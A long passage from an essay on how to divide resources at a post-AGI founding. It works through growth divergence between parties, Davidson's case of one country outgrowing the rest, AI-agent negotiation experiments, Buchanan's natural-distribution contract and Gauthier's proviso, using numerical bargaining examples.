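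Applied to A and B, a one-time levy and an annual one have different effects. Suppose a levy at the start leaves them with 50% each, after which they again grow at 12% and 8%. A still has 67% after 20 years, because the levy does nothing about the difference in growth. Now suppose that they start at 60 and 40, and that each year they pay 4% of their holdings into a pool and share it equally. A has 66% after 20 years and settles at about 69%, when without the levy its share would approach 100%. (These figures assume that the levy leaves both growth rates unchanged, which is exactly what Albrecht disputes.)

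Giving B a stake in the assets that grow fastest would reduce the difference in growth rates. Korinek and Lockwood list several such measures to take before AI displaces labour, including sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI and "Universal Basic Capital", meaning broad public ownership of AI companies. A framework that adopts any of these measures settles part of the distribution instead of leaving the whole question until later.

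### When one country outgrows the others

In Trammell and Patel's account, A pulls ahead because it saves more or earns more. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay he calls speculative, describes how a gap could widen between countries that behave identically. He asks whether a leading country could use economic growth alone to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its terms on all others.

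Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with eight times the output of another keeps that ratio as long as both grow at the same rate. After AGI, countries could invest output in AI systems and robots that do more work, which produces more output, and so on. Growth could then keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start and $k$ is the same for every country. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its output, so a larger economy grows faster just because it is larger. Suppose A starts with an output of 60 and B with 40, and they neither trade nor share technology. By the time A's output has doubled to 120, B's has reached 60, and A has 67% of the total. When A's has grown tenfold to 600, B's is 100 and A has 86%.

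Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with each other. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that the country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

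Such a country would still depend on others for essential goods, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Davidson considers a case where a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and its output would soon recover if it were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also threaten to end trade unless it got terms that let it keep outgrowing everyone else. This threat would be easier to believe than A's earlier threat to destroy B's 10 units, which would also have hurt A, because a leader that cared most about dominance might prefer to end trade.

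The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most new robots would start out in other countries. To prevent copying, the government would have to stop many profitable sales and block spies and hackers. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips.

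A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI systems hold all the important knowledge, no human could leak it as an employee or get close to it as a spy. Even if the commenter is wrong, copying might only keep shares where they were. If Trammell and Patel are right about catch-up growth, a country with the same technology but less capital stays behind.

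Members of a leading bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else, because a faction within the bloc could later do the same to them. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against it from the start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or AI-enabled commitments could reassure the members. A single country does not have this problem, because its government can stop a faction from splitting off.

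Davidson adds that a grab for space resources could make a lead permanent, as MacAskill fears, even without making it larger. If each country took resources in proportion to its output, a 60 to 40 split would stay the same, but the smaller country would lose its chance to catch up once growth on Earth slowed. A smaller country that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to settle the division early, though how likely anyone is to get far enough ahead is a separate question.

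### Buying a better negotiator

Several experiments test whether a stronger AI system gets better terms for the person it represents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller, and negotiations ran for up to 30 rounds. Only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. The researchers compared negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained against itself with those in which it faced three weaker models, using only the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weaker models got about 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 when selling the same goods and paid about 2% more when buying them.

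In one contrary result, buyers' agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford and got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues also warn that such models are very sensitive to the wording of their instructions and that real negotiations may differ from the simulation.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried a more realistic experiment. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of its employees each received $100 and had an AI agent buy and sell belongings for them. The agents worked from short interviews, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's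 smallest. Participants exchanged actual goods according to the 186 deals that agents made in one of the Opus-only markets.

On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

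Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. So a party with a weak agent may not realise that it should object. The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items in a friendly market, and Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot.

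A stronger model can win less for its own side. In the simulated supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini made $3,349 per deal as buyer, while GPT-5.2 made $2,059. GPT-5.2 struck more balanced deals that left more for the seller.

Agents may also fail to use their principals' advantages. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes tests that varied the quality of each side's fallback and the time pressure it faced. The models mostly did not adjust to either. Sellers in weak positions still opened with extremely high prices, and models often conceded more when in the stronger position. If founding delegations relied on systems like these, A's better fallback would count for less than Nash's formula predicts. But A would have good reason to train or instruct its agents to use that advantage.

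Whether wealth buys a lasting advantage here depends partly on the price of capable agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers whether large firms could deploy more agents than small competitors can afford, or whether falling costs could put capable agents within everyone's reach. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies, a basic level of service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A founding framework could go further and give every delegation the same system, which would cost far less than equalising their wealth. But this would not change the fallbacks, so after 20 years two equally skilled negotiators would still divide the resource 63 to 37.

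## Buchanan's contract from the natural distribution

The economist James Buchanan argued that people have to start from unequal fallbacks like those A and B bring to the talks, which have so far looked like a defect that a founding framework should correct. His book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) tries to explain how self-interested people could agree on law and property even if they are unequal from the beginning. Many defenders of a free society imagine its members as equals when they choose its rules, and Buchanan thought this left them open to the obvious reply that people are not equals. He uses the contract he describes as a model for understanding what holds a legal order together and how people might change it, and does not claim that anyone ever signed it.

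*Buchanan and the social contract* argues that until the 1970s Buchanan thought people could cooperate spontaneously. The deterioration he saw in American society then persuaded him that they need a contract and a political authority to enforce it.

### Two people on an island

The argument begins in the book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, with two people on separate islands. Neither owns anything in a legal sense. Each person's preferences, abilities and surroundings determine how hard they work and how much they get. They need no law because neither affects the other.

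Buchanan then puts them on the same island. Both now draw on the same natural resources, so each finds it harder to get food. If they store food, each has to spend effort hiding and guarding it. Each can also now take food from the other, which may yield more than gathering. The better producer may be bad at raiding or at defending a store, and so won't necessarily end up with more food.

Suppose A and B at first leave each other alone, with A working six units to get ten bananas and B working five units to get twelve. This cannot last, because each would gain by raiding if he expected the other to stay peaceful. The other responds by guarding more or raiding back. The process stops when neither could do better by changing only his own mix of producing, guarding and taking. Buchanan calls what each person has at that point the natural distribution, a term he takes from the economist Winston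 Bush.

The natural distribution is wasteful but fairly predictable. Each person knows roughly what he will end up with, and Buchanan says that something like property has emerged from the struggle. He thinks no contract can come earlier, because until the struggle settles down, nobody knows what he would have without an agreement, and so nobody can tell whether a proposed agreement would be an improvement. In bargaining theory's terms, the natural distribution is the disagreement point.

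Taken literally, this would mean that people have to fight before they can negotiate, but a shared estimate of each side's strength seems to be enough. Buchanan writes that the natural distribution will affect the final terms "whether or not this is ever actually realized", and in his next chapter people bargain over what they imagine anarchy would bring. If the parties cannot agree on an estimate, they may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both.

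### How unequal the natural distribution would be

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that conflict often narrows the gap between richer and poorer contenders, because the poorer side has reason to put relatively more of its resources into fighting. The richer side gains in relative terms only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in fighting brings a large advantage in results.

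A made-up contest illustrates this. A has 60 units of effort and B has 40, and each divides them between producing and fighting. All their products go into one pile, and each takes a share of the pile equal to its share of the fighting effort. If they put $f_A$ and $f_B$ into fighting, A gets

$$\frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}\,(100 - f_A - f_B),$$

and B gets the rest. Neither can improve on its choice when both put 25 units into fighting. That leaves a pile of 50, and each takes 25. If they had left each other alone, A would have had 60 and B 40. B devotes over 60% of its effort to fighting and A only about 40%. A's extra effort goes into production, and so into a pile that B helps itself to.

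If the contest is much more decisive, so that shares depend on the tenth power of fighting effort, B puts all 40 units into fighting and A puts in about 44. A then takes about 72% of the 16 units that remain, up from 60%, but both are far poorer than before.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested these ideas in 24 experiments with 279 subjects, who chose between production and conflict. The experiments tested whether subjects would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own choice, or would hold back from conflict and earn more as a group. Buchanan defines the natural distribution as this kind of equilibrium, which is a different idea from Nash's bargaining rule. The results overwhelmingly supported the Nash equilibrium, although subjects typically cooperated a little more than it predicts. They also supported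 the paradox of power.

Some subjects had the same partner throughout, while others had a randomly chosen partner each round. Behaviour was further from the equilibrium when partners stayed the same, and it was further in the sixteenth round than in the experiment as a whole. Durham and colleagues interpret this as learning to cooperate. It fits Buchanan's view that two people who keep meeting can restrain each other without a government, whereas members of a large group cannot. But even fixed partners did not come close to disarming.

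These findings reduce one worry about bargaining from the natural distribution. The earlier illustration of a 20-year delay assumed that the parties would split a contested resource in proportion to their wealth. If the poorer side fights harder, that assumption overstates A's advantage, and the later division would be closer to even. This holds only while fighting is fairly indecisive, because a party that expects to win outright has no such reason to worry about a desperate opponent.

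### The first agreement

In the natural distribution, both people spend effort on guarding and raiding that they could spend on producing, so both can gain by agreeing to guard and raid less. Neither would cut back alone, but each will if the other agrees to do the same. Buchanan calls this agreement a disarmament contract and regards it as the beginning of law. It settles very little, since A promises to limit his raids on B's store without conceding that B has any right to what is in it.

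Many disarmament contracts would make both people better off. Buchanan expects them to choose a simple one that both can easily recognise, such as a ban on all raiding, so that each person keeps what he produces. The result would resemble the property rights in John Locke's theory, in which people own the product of their labour. For Buchanan, however, the appeal of this rule is only its convenience. It has no special moral status before the contract, and sometimes one side would refuse it.

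He shows this with a diagram, but made-up numbers also work. Suppose A could produce 20 units undisturbed and B only 4. Without law, B lives mainly by stealing from A, which leaves A with 12 and B with 7, and the other 5 units go unproduced. B will reject a contract under which each keeps his own product, because 4 is less than 7, so A has to hand something over first. Any transfer between 3 and 8 units leaves both better off than under anarchy, and the Nash formula would set the transfer at 5.5.

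So Buchanan, who distrusted the growth of government, concludes that some redistribution may have to come before anyone can have secure property. Pierre Lemieux, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2018, recalls that as a libertarian he found this disturbing, since it could justify the welfare state. He still considers the logic unassailable within Buchanan's framework. It is a peculiar justification for a welfare state, though, because A would have no reason to transfer anything to B if B were just as poor but unable to steal.

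The payment can be a rule instead of goods. Buchanan imagines someone who would gain little from disarmament and is reluctant to sign. The others could offer him a clause that progressive income taxes will pay for public goods, and he may sign because of it if he expects to earn less than average. This is a kind of deferral, since he accepts a smaller share today in exchange for a rule that should raise his income later. How much he gains depends on whether the rule survives after he gives up his means of attack.

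If one person is far stronger than the others, the contract can establish slavery instead of disarmament. He could kill them, but he may prefer to let them produce food and then seize nearly all of it. The weak might then agree to work for him if he let them keep a little more than bare subsistence. He would save the effort of seizing the food, so both sides would gain. Buchanan admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous" interpretation of slavery, and says he includes it to make his framework fully general. As with the disarmament contract, each party prefers the slave contract to the natural distribution.

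### From 10 and 2 to 15 and 7

Buchanan's fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, gives a numerical example of a bargain and its revision. In anarchy, A ends up with 10 units and B with 2, net of the costs of fighting. After they disarm, A has 15 and B has 7. Each gains 5, which is also what the Nash formula would give if the total is 22. B's share rises from a sixth to almost a third, but A still has 8 more units than B.

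With only two people, the contract can enforce itself, because each knows that breaking it would return them both to anarchy. In a large group, no single theft has much effect on how others behave, so everyone has a reason to cheat. The members therefore appoint an enforcer, the state. In the fourth chapter, Buchanan compares it to a referee whom two boys choose for a game of marbles after they have divided the marbles between them. The referee enforces the rules but does not decide who gets which marbles.

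Some time later, A comes to believe that the two have become equally strong and that a return to anarchy would leave each with 6. The division of 15 and 7 now looks fragile. Buchanan suggests that A may willingly move to, say, 13 and 9 to make the order more secure. With fallbacks of 6 and 6, the Nash formula would give 11 each. Buchanan does not explain why he chose 13 and 9, but there are reasons A might offer less than the formula requires.

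B does not want anarchy either, since B has 7 under the present contract and would have 6 without it. Ending the contract would cause A to lose 9 units and B only 1, which would give B a large threat advantage if A believed B would accept that loss. If anarchy is only an outside option, it is worth less to both of them than what they already have, and A's 15 and B's 7 could stand. A might still concede something, since B could cheat in small ways without ending the contract, or could misjudge what anarchy would bring.

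A may also be unsure about the change in strength. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that anarchy would bring 10 and 2, as before, or 6 and 6. The expected fallbacks are 8 and 4, and the Nash formula then gives exactly 13 and 9. Alternatively, B may not have noticed the change. In Buchanan's example, the new estimate is A's, so A can make a modest offer before B realises that it could ask for more.

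The same reasoning works in the other direction. If the gap in the parties' strength widened during a delay and the fallbacks became 11 for A and 1 for B, the formula would give A 16 and B 6. Under Buchanan's rules, A could not take the extra unit without B's consent. But B would rather have 6 than 1, and might consent if it thought A was ready to abandon the contract. A contract that people adjust to match their current strength gives the weaker party no lasting protection.

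### Renegotiation expectations

Most people never agreed to the rules they live under, and a promise made by their ancestors gives them little moral reason to obey. Buchanan therefore asks what terms people would expect to get if everyone renegotiated the rules today, which he calls their renegotiation expectations. People are more likely to obey the law voluntarily if their present position falls within the range of these expectations, and more likely to break it if they could expect much better terms.

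Buchanan imagines a settlement under which 0.001% of behaviour violates the agreed rights. The founders' sons inherit their positions but feel less bound by the agreement, and some could now expect better terms. With the same enforcement, violations rise tenfold to 0.01%. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. He thinks it may have little choice but to renegotiate, since democratic citizens tend to lose the will to punish.

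In a large community, then, people who have a lot to lose will concede something only if they doubt that the state will protect their holdings. Buchanan illustrates this with three people who would have 10, 2 and 2 in anarchy and who agree on 15, 7 and 7. If the person with 15 later thinks that anarchy would now give each of them 6, he will still refuse any reduction as long as he trusts the state to protect his share.

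Buchanan expects owners of land and other physical assets to support reform more often than people who live by their skills, because an heir might lose everything in a collapse, while someone with unusual strength or intelligence would still have it. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel describe it, would shift almost all income to the kind of asset that Buchanan considers most vulnerable. The owners of those assets would then have strong reasons to compromise early, unless the same technology also let them defend what they own.

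In the last chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan applies this approach to a modern democracy. In his example, a rich man's asset brings in $100,000 a year, and the government takes half in tax. A poor man earns $5,000 from his work. The government spends the $50,000 on projects that are worth $10,000 to the rich man and $20,000 to the poor man. In effect, the rich man has $60,000 and the poor man $25,000, and the other $20,000 is wasted. The rich man offers to hand over a third of his asset if the poor man agrees to abolish the government's budget. The rich man would then have $66,667 and the poor man $38,333.

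The poor man can bargain with his vote, just as the rich man can bargain with his asset. Buchanan asks how the poor could press their claims on the wealth of the rich other than by voting, and why they would accept strict limits on redistribution without getting something in return.

Here the poor man takes property now and gives up a claim on future decisions, which is the opposite of deferring. Whether that is wise depends on what happens to the property. If his third of the asset grew at 8% a year while the rich man's two thirds grew at 12%, he would hold about a fifth of their combined assets after 20 years, and he would have signed away the power to tax the difference. Buchanan's example leaves out this risk because it compares the two men's incomes in a single year.

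### "We start from here"

Buchanan insists that any proposal for reform has to begin with the rules and rights that exist now. "We start from here," he writes in the fifth chapter, and the useful question is how to get somewhere better. He denies that this defends the status quo, since almost everyone, himself included, would prefer some other arrangement. But a state cannot enforce the rights of an arrangement that nobody has put in place, however attractive it may be.

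His denial is partly convincing. He thinks existing rights can become unsustainable, and he expects the people who benefit from them to give some of them up. He even calls for a "constitutional revolution", meaning a large change that everyone could in principle accept. But he rules out a large change that some people would reject, however unjustly they came by what they have, so anyone who benefits from the existing rules can veto changes to them.

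This leads to the main objection, that Buchanan's theory turns force into legitimate property. Someone who would have little in anarchy because others could rob him will accept poor terms, and his acceptance then counts as consent. The contract therefore reflects who could have harmed whom. David Gauthier, another contract theorist, refuses to start from the natural distribution for this reason. Rawls avoids it by having people choose principles without knowing their own position.

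Buchanan raises a version of the objection himself. He asks what can justify the status quo if nobody ever made an original contract, if people feel no duty to keep it, and if governments and individuals have violated it many times. He answers that people have to evaluate the status quo as if it were a legitimate contract, whatever its history, and then look for changes that all or nearly all of them would accept. He asks anyone who would impose a fairer distribution instead, "who is to do the imposing?" No earlier contract gave any person or majority that right. Buchanan argues that if some authority can take half of what a person owns without his agreement, he never really owned it.

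The reply has some force against a reformer who assumes that a benevolent government will carry out his plan. Whoever can impose a fair distribution can also impose an unfair one, and the people who lose by it may try to reverse it. But the argument applies equally to the existing distribution. If past violence produced some of today's holdings, someone imposed those too, without the authority of any earlier contract. Buchanan nevertheless requires consent only for changing them. There may be practical reasons to start from present holdings, but those reasons don't show that the holdings are fair.

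Buchanan might answer that he is explaining how order arises and does not claim that it is just, since he says he wants to avoid relying on external norms. But he also writes that a government earns legitimacy by keeping most people's claims within what they could reasonably expect from renegotiation. By that standard, someone who could expect almost nothing from a new negotiation has almost no complaint, and a person living under the slave contract might have none. This makes a government's legitimacy depend on how much power people have, and it is hard to see why it should.

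Buchanan also leaves unclear whose consent the contract needs. Lemieux points out that he allows changes on which "all or substantially all" members agree, without saying how many that is or how anyone would know. In a founding deliberation, a unanimity rule would let any party hold out for better terms, while a looser rule would let the majority impose terms on those it left out. Buchanan gives the parties no way to choose between the two rules.

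Buchanan has a mechanism that can correct an unfair start. As people's strength changes, the old terms become harder to enforce, and those who benefit from them have a reason to compromise. But he admits that they may not, especially if they control the government. They may think themselves invulnerable, which makes revolution or collapse more likely. He also accepts that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, so the mechanism works only if the government eventually becomes reluctant to enforce the old ones.

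This fits badly with his view, in the fourth chapter, that ideally enforcement "might be mechanically programmed in advance of law violation". An enforcer programmed that way would never grow reluctant, and in the three-person example A would never have to offer anyone a better deal. If the parties to a founding set up a perfectly reliable enforcer first and put off the division of resources, a party that already held a lot would risk little by keeping it. The weaker parties would need to get their transfer, or a guaranteed share, written into the rules before the enforcer started work.

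## Gauthier's bargaining baseline without coercion

In Buchanan's theory even a slave contract counts as an agreement, because both sides prefer it to the struggle it replaces. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that rational people would not keep such an agreement. He thinks cooperation tends to be unstable unless everyone enters the bargain without anything they gained at the others' expense.

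The book tries to derive morality from rational choice. Gauthier argues that people who care nothing for each other would still accept limits on how they pursue their own ends, because each does better when everyone keeps to those limits. Which limits they would accept depends on where they start. The initial bargaining position is what each person has before the bargain and keeps regardless of its terms, so they negotiate only over the surplus beyond it.

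Buchanan puts the initial position at the natural distribution. Another candidate, which Gauthier attributes to the economist John Harsanyi, is the threat point, the outcome if both sides carried out their most effective threats. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, credits the same idea to Nash, whose 1953 model let the parties choose their threats. In the earlier example, where A could destroy B's 10 units by giving up 5 of its own, the threat point was 35 and 0. Gauthier rejects both for essentially the same reason, that they let people profit in the bargain from what they have done, or could do, to each other.

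### The proviso

Gauthier replaces them with a rule that applies before any agreement. John Locke held that people may take land out of common use if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought this condition was meant to ensure that nobody makes others worse off. Gauthier's slightly weaker version, which he calls the proviso, forbids worsening another person's situation except to avoid worsening one's own.

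The test is what each person could have expected if the other had been absent. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes Gauthier's example of a drowning man. Someone who hears his cries and walks on has failed to better his situation, but someone who pushed him in has worsened it. The proviso doesn't forbid every harm. Suppose a household upstream dumps its waste in a river and spoils the water for a household below, and the two have no other dealings. The upstream household is no better off than if nobody lived below, so it has not gained by the harm and has not violated the proviso.

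Gauthier derives rights from the proviso in several steps, none of which requires people to end up equal. People have an exclusive right to use their own bodies and abilities. Anyone who takes a crop that someone else has grown must make up the grower's whole loss, though at this stage of the argument the taker need not pay the price the grower could have charged. Finally, people may claim land for their own exclusive use if the others end up no worse off than when everyone used it in common. Gauthier imagines an island where Eve, the head of one of several families, wants a plot of her own. If she can count on keeping it, she will farm it more intensively. She can then live on a smaller area, leave more land to the others and offer them more to trade.

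### Dividing the 100 units

Gauthier divides the surplus by a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing anyone else below the initial position. Call this claim $c$, the party's own initial position $d$, and what it finally receives $x$. Its relative concession is the fraction of the possible gain that it gives up:

$$\frac{c - x}{c - d}.$$

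The parties choose the division that minimizes the largest relative concession. If the initial positions are 40 and 10 and the total is 100, A can claim up to 90 and B up to 60. Each gives up half of its possible gain, and they end at 65 and 35, as under the Nash formula.

The two rules give different results if the parties value extra units differently. In the earlier case, where B's utility was the square root of what it got, Nash's rule gave A about 67 units and B about 33, while minimax relative concession gives them about 62 and 38. Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, argues that whether Gauthier's theory of distributive justice is compelling depends essentially on minimax relative concession. He also calls the theory partial, because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours.

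But the choice of initial position can matter much more than the choice of rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers that are not Gauthier's, that A and B farm separately, and A produces 25 units a year and B 20. Then A seizes half of B's land. B now produces 10 units, and A, who has better tools, produces 15 on the seized land, for a total of 40. If they could produce 100 by cooperating, bargaining from this point would give A 65 and B 35. Under the proviso, A cannot bring its gains from the seizure to the bargain, so the initial position is 25 and 20, what each produces when the other leaves it alone. The surplus is then 55, and A gets 52.5 and B 47.5.

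A's lead shrinks from 30 units to 5, which remain because A is the better producer. Gauthier thinks A should keep this lead. People's talents determine what they would get if they lived alone, and he sees no reason why talents should stop counting once people cooperate. The proviso prevents holdings from affecting the bargain through threats, but they can still affect it through exit, since a party that would do well alone still gets more.

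Gauthier removes differences in voice by assuming that an ideally rational self represents each person at the table, so nobody bargains better than anyone else. Lehning finds this ad hoc, because other differences in ability still affect the result. Gauthier told Lehning in conversation that he distinguishes productive abilities from skills such as bargaining. That distinction is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but real delegations would need something like identical advisers to bargain with equal skill.

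The proviso does not always help the poorer side, because it removes the leverage people get from harming others, and sometimes the poor have no other leverage. In the earlier example where B lived mainly by stealing, bargaining from the natural distribution gave B 9.5 units, because A had to give B some goods in return for peace. Under the proviso, the initial position is what each could produce undisturbed, which is 20 for A and 4 for B. If they can gain only by disarming, there is nothing left to share, and B gets 4.

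The proviso also does not correct for unequal growth that involves no coercion. Suppose A and B wait 20 years before they bargain, and neither interferes with the other's land. What each could produce alone grows at 12% a year for A and 8% for B, so the initial position becomes about 241 for A and 93 for B. If cooperation still adds 55 units, A gets 69% of the total, compared with 52.5% if they had bargained at the start. A framework that deferred the division and strictly enforced the proviso in the meantime would still let the shares diverge as Trammell and Patel describe.

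Gauthier was not entirely consistent about which holdings count. In the book, people bring to the bargain their own abilities, the fruits of their labour, and goods they acquired first or through exchange without taking advantage of anyone. But in a lecture two years earlier, which Lehning quotes, he wrote that people should choose moral principles as if society did not exist yet. They could bring only natural assets, not advantages that "the actual workings of society have conferred upon them". On that version, A could use its skill as a farmer but not an inherited farm. It is hard to say what states or companies could bring, since nearly everything they have comes from the workings of society.

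### Masters and slaves

Gauthier makes his case against coerced bargains with a parable. In a society of masters and slaves, the masters spend a great deal on guarding and punishing the slaves, who suffer for it. Both groups would gain if the slaves served willingly and the masters stopped using force. They agree to this, and the masters give up their means of coercion. The former slaves then see no reason to keep serving, and stop.

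The slaves would have accepted almost any terms while the masters could still whip them, because they were making concessions to avoid the whip. Once the masters can no longer whip them, the former slaves would get nothing in return for those concessions. In the numerical example, B accepts 35 units because it would otherwise have 10. After A has given back the land and disbanded its guards, B can produce 20 alone and could expect 47.5 from a new bargain. If B kept to the original terms, it would give up 12.5 units to avoid coercion that A can no longer carry out.

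Buchanan would answer that everyone has to keep the terms because breaking them would bring back the natural distribution. As Torek explains, Gauthier calls this threat unreal because a return to fighting benefits nobody. Gauthier adds that paying former predators would encourage others to raid and coerce before they bargain.

The claim that nobody would benefit needs qualifying. If B refuses to cooperate on any terms, A has only 25 units and could get 40 by going back to seizing land, so A's threat is real if it can still use force. The threat is unreal only if B offers to continue at 52.5 and 47.5, because A would then lose 12.5 units by returning to the struggle. But if A insisted on 65, B would lose even more by holding out, since it would get 10 instead of 35. Each can therefore call the other's threat a bluff. The parable avoids this stalemate because the masters have given up their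 weapons. A master who kept his might go on receiving service for a long time.

Gauthier accepts that coerced terms can persist. He writes that cooperation without the proviso usually depends on ideology, long-established history or one side's better technology, and that relying on any of these fails to respect the parties as equally rational. This limits how far the parable applies to a founding after AGI, because unfair terms could last if one party had an automatic enforcer of the kind Buchanan imagined. The parable is more reassuring about parties that actually disarm or that need each other's willing work.

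### Whether the strong would accept the proviso

In Gauthier's theory, people accept the proviso only to the extent that they expect to gain from cooperating with each other. The masters in the parable want the slaves' labour. If machines could do that work, the masters would lose nothing if the former slaves refused to serve, and they would have no self-interested reason to treat them fairly.

But suppose the parties do need each other. Gauthier still has to explain why B should turn down 65 to 35 when accepting it is better for B than having no deal. His answer relies on dispositions, which are settled ways of responding to offers that others can usually detect. As Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, a "broadly compliant" person joins any scheme that leaves her better off than no cooperation, while a "narrowly compliant" person joins only if she gets at least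 a fair share. If everyone is broadly compliant, others can demand most of the benefits and get them, but if everyone is narrowly compliant, anyone who demands too much is excluded. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be narrowly compliant, and that the strong gain nothing by demanding more than their due.

Koons recounts a flaw that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in this. In a large society, one person's refusal to deal with greedy people has almost no effect on how many people are greedy. She loses every chance to deal with them, while everyone else benefits from whatever deterrence her refusal provides. Koons illustrates this with two people deciding whether to hold out for fair terms. If both hold out, each gets 2. If both accept whatever they can get, each gets 1. If only one holds out, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by accepting, whatever the other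 does, so both end up with 1. A small country that refuses to sign an unfair treaty could be like the person who holds out alone if its neighbours sign.

To fix this, Koons proposes a disposition to cooperate only on fair terms and only with others who have the same disposition. Someone with it refuses to cooperate with people who accept unfair terms as well as with those who demand them. Each person then gets 3 if both hold out and 2 if both accept. If only one accepts, that person gets 1 and the holdout gets 0, so nobody gains any longer by being the only one to accept.

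A society in which everyone accepts unfair terms is also stable, because no one gains by being the only one to hold out. Koons thinks rational people would coordinate on the outcome they both prefer. This is plausible for two people who can talk to each other, but it seems much less likely for 190 countries with different debts and allies. The repair shows that fair bargaining could sustain itself once most parties practised it, but not how they would get there.

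It also works for any standard of fairness that everyone shares. Koons compares choosing a standard to rowers settling on a common rhythm. Rowers usually keep the rhythm they already have, and he expects a society to keep its existing idea of a fair share, however arbitrary. That idea could be one that earlier conquests helped to establish.

### No interaction or no agreement

Koons then asks why the initial position should be what people would have if they left each other alone. Someone who walks away from a social contract still lives among other people, who now have no agreement with her and may rob her. That suggests starting from what people would have without an agreement, as Buchanan does.

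One reason not to base people's shares on how they would fare in a fight is that they would then arm themselves to improve their starting point. In Koons's illustration, each of two people gets 3 if neither preys on the other and 2 if both do. If their shares depend on how they would fare in a fight, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1, so both become predators. If shares depend on what each would have if left alone, predation only wastes effort, and both stay peaceful.

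Koons replies that the parties could avoid the arms race by estimating how each would do in a fight with only its native strength and abilities, ignoring everything anyone had spent on weapons or defences. Nobody could then gain by arming. This meets the objection about waste, but people would still have to concede more to a strong neighbour because he could hurt them. The estimate would also be very hard to make for countries, because their strength without their armies depends on population and territory, which earlier armies may have won.

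He also considers three people, one strong and unproductive and two weak and productive. If the strong one's share leaves the other two worse off than they would be without her, they have good reason to join forces and kill or confine her. Koons concludes that nobody can expect a share so large that the others would be better off cooperating without them. This conclusion is about what people can claim, not about the initial position.

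Gauthier revised his own theory in this direction. In the book, he says only that people's claims are limited by the extent of their participation. According to Koons, he held in two later responses to critics that each person can claim at most what is left after the others receive what they would get by cooperating among themselves. For example, if A, B and C can produce 100 units together and A and C can produce 70 without B, then B can claim at most 30.

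Koons argues that the dispute over the initial position matters less as a society grows, since nearly everyone's share approaches what that person adds. That would also limit what people could gain from threats, but it would leave little for anyone whose contribution is small. If A, B and C together produce 100 units, and A and C could produce 98 without B, B could claim only 2.

The later version also lets coalitions gain an advantage. Koons imagines three people choosing between two schemes. One gives each of them 2, and the other gives the first two 3 each and the third 1.5. If they bargain separately, the revised rule selects the equal scheme. But if the first two bind themselves to act as a bloc, each can count the 1 unit they would get from cooperating without the third as their initial position, and can claim up to 5. The rule then selects the unequal scheme. The bloc has not robbed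 anyone, so the proviso does not forbid this. A group of countries that settled its own terms before inviting others to a founding convention would have the same advantage.

Torek points out one difficulty with the test of absence. A person who farms the best land may force someone else onto poorer land. If the displaced person takes enough of the farmer's crop to reach what she would have had without him, she has not bettered herself through the interaction, so she has not broken the proviso. The farmer worked for the crop, but the soil would have been fertile without him. Suppose that in A's absence B would have had the better field and produced 24 units instead of 20. B may then take 4 units from A, which moves the initial position to 21 for A and 24 for B.

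| Initial position | A and B before the bargain | Division of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Threat point, if A can destroy B's holdings | 35 and 0 | 67.5 / 32.5 |
| Natural distribution after A seizes land | 40 and 10 | 65 / 35 |
| What each produces when left alone | 25 and 20 | 52.5 / 47.5 |
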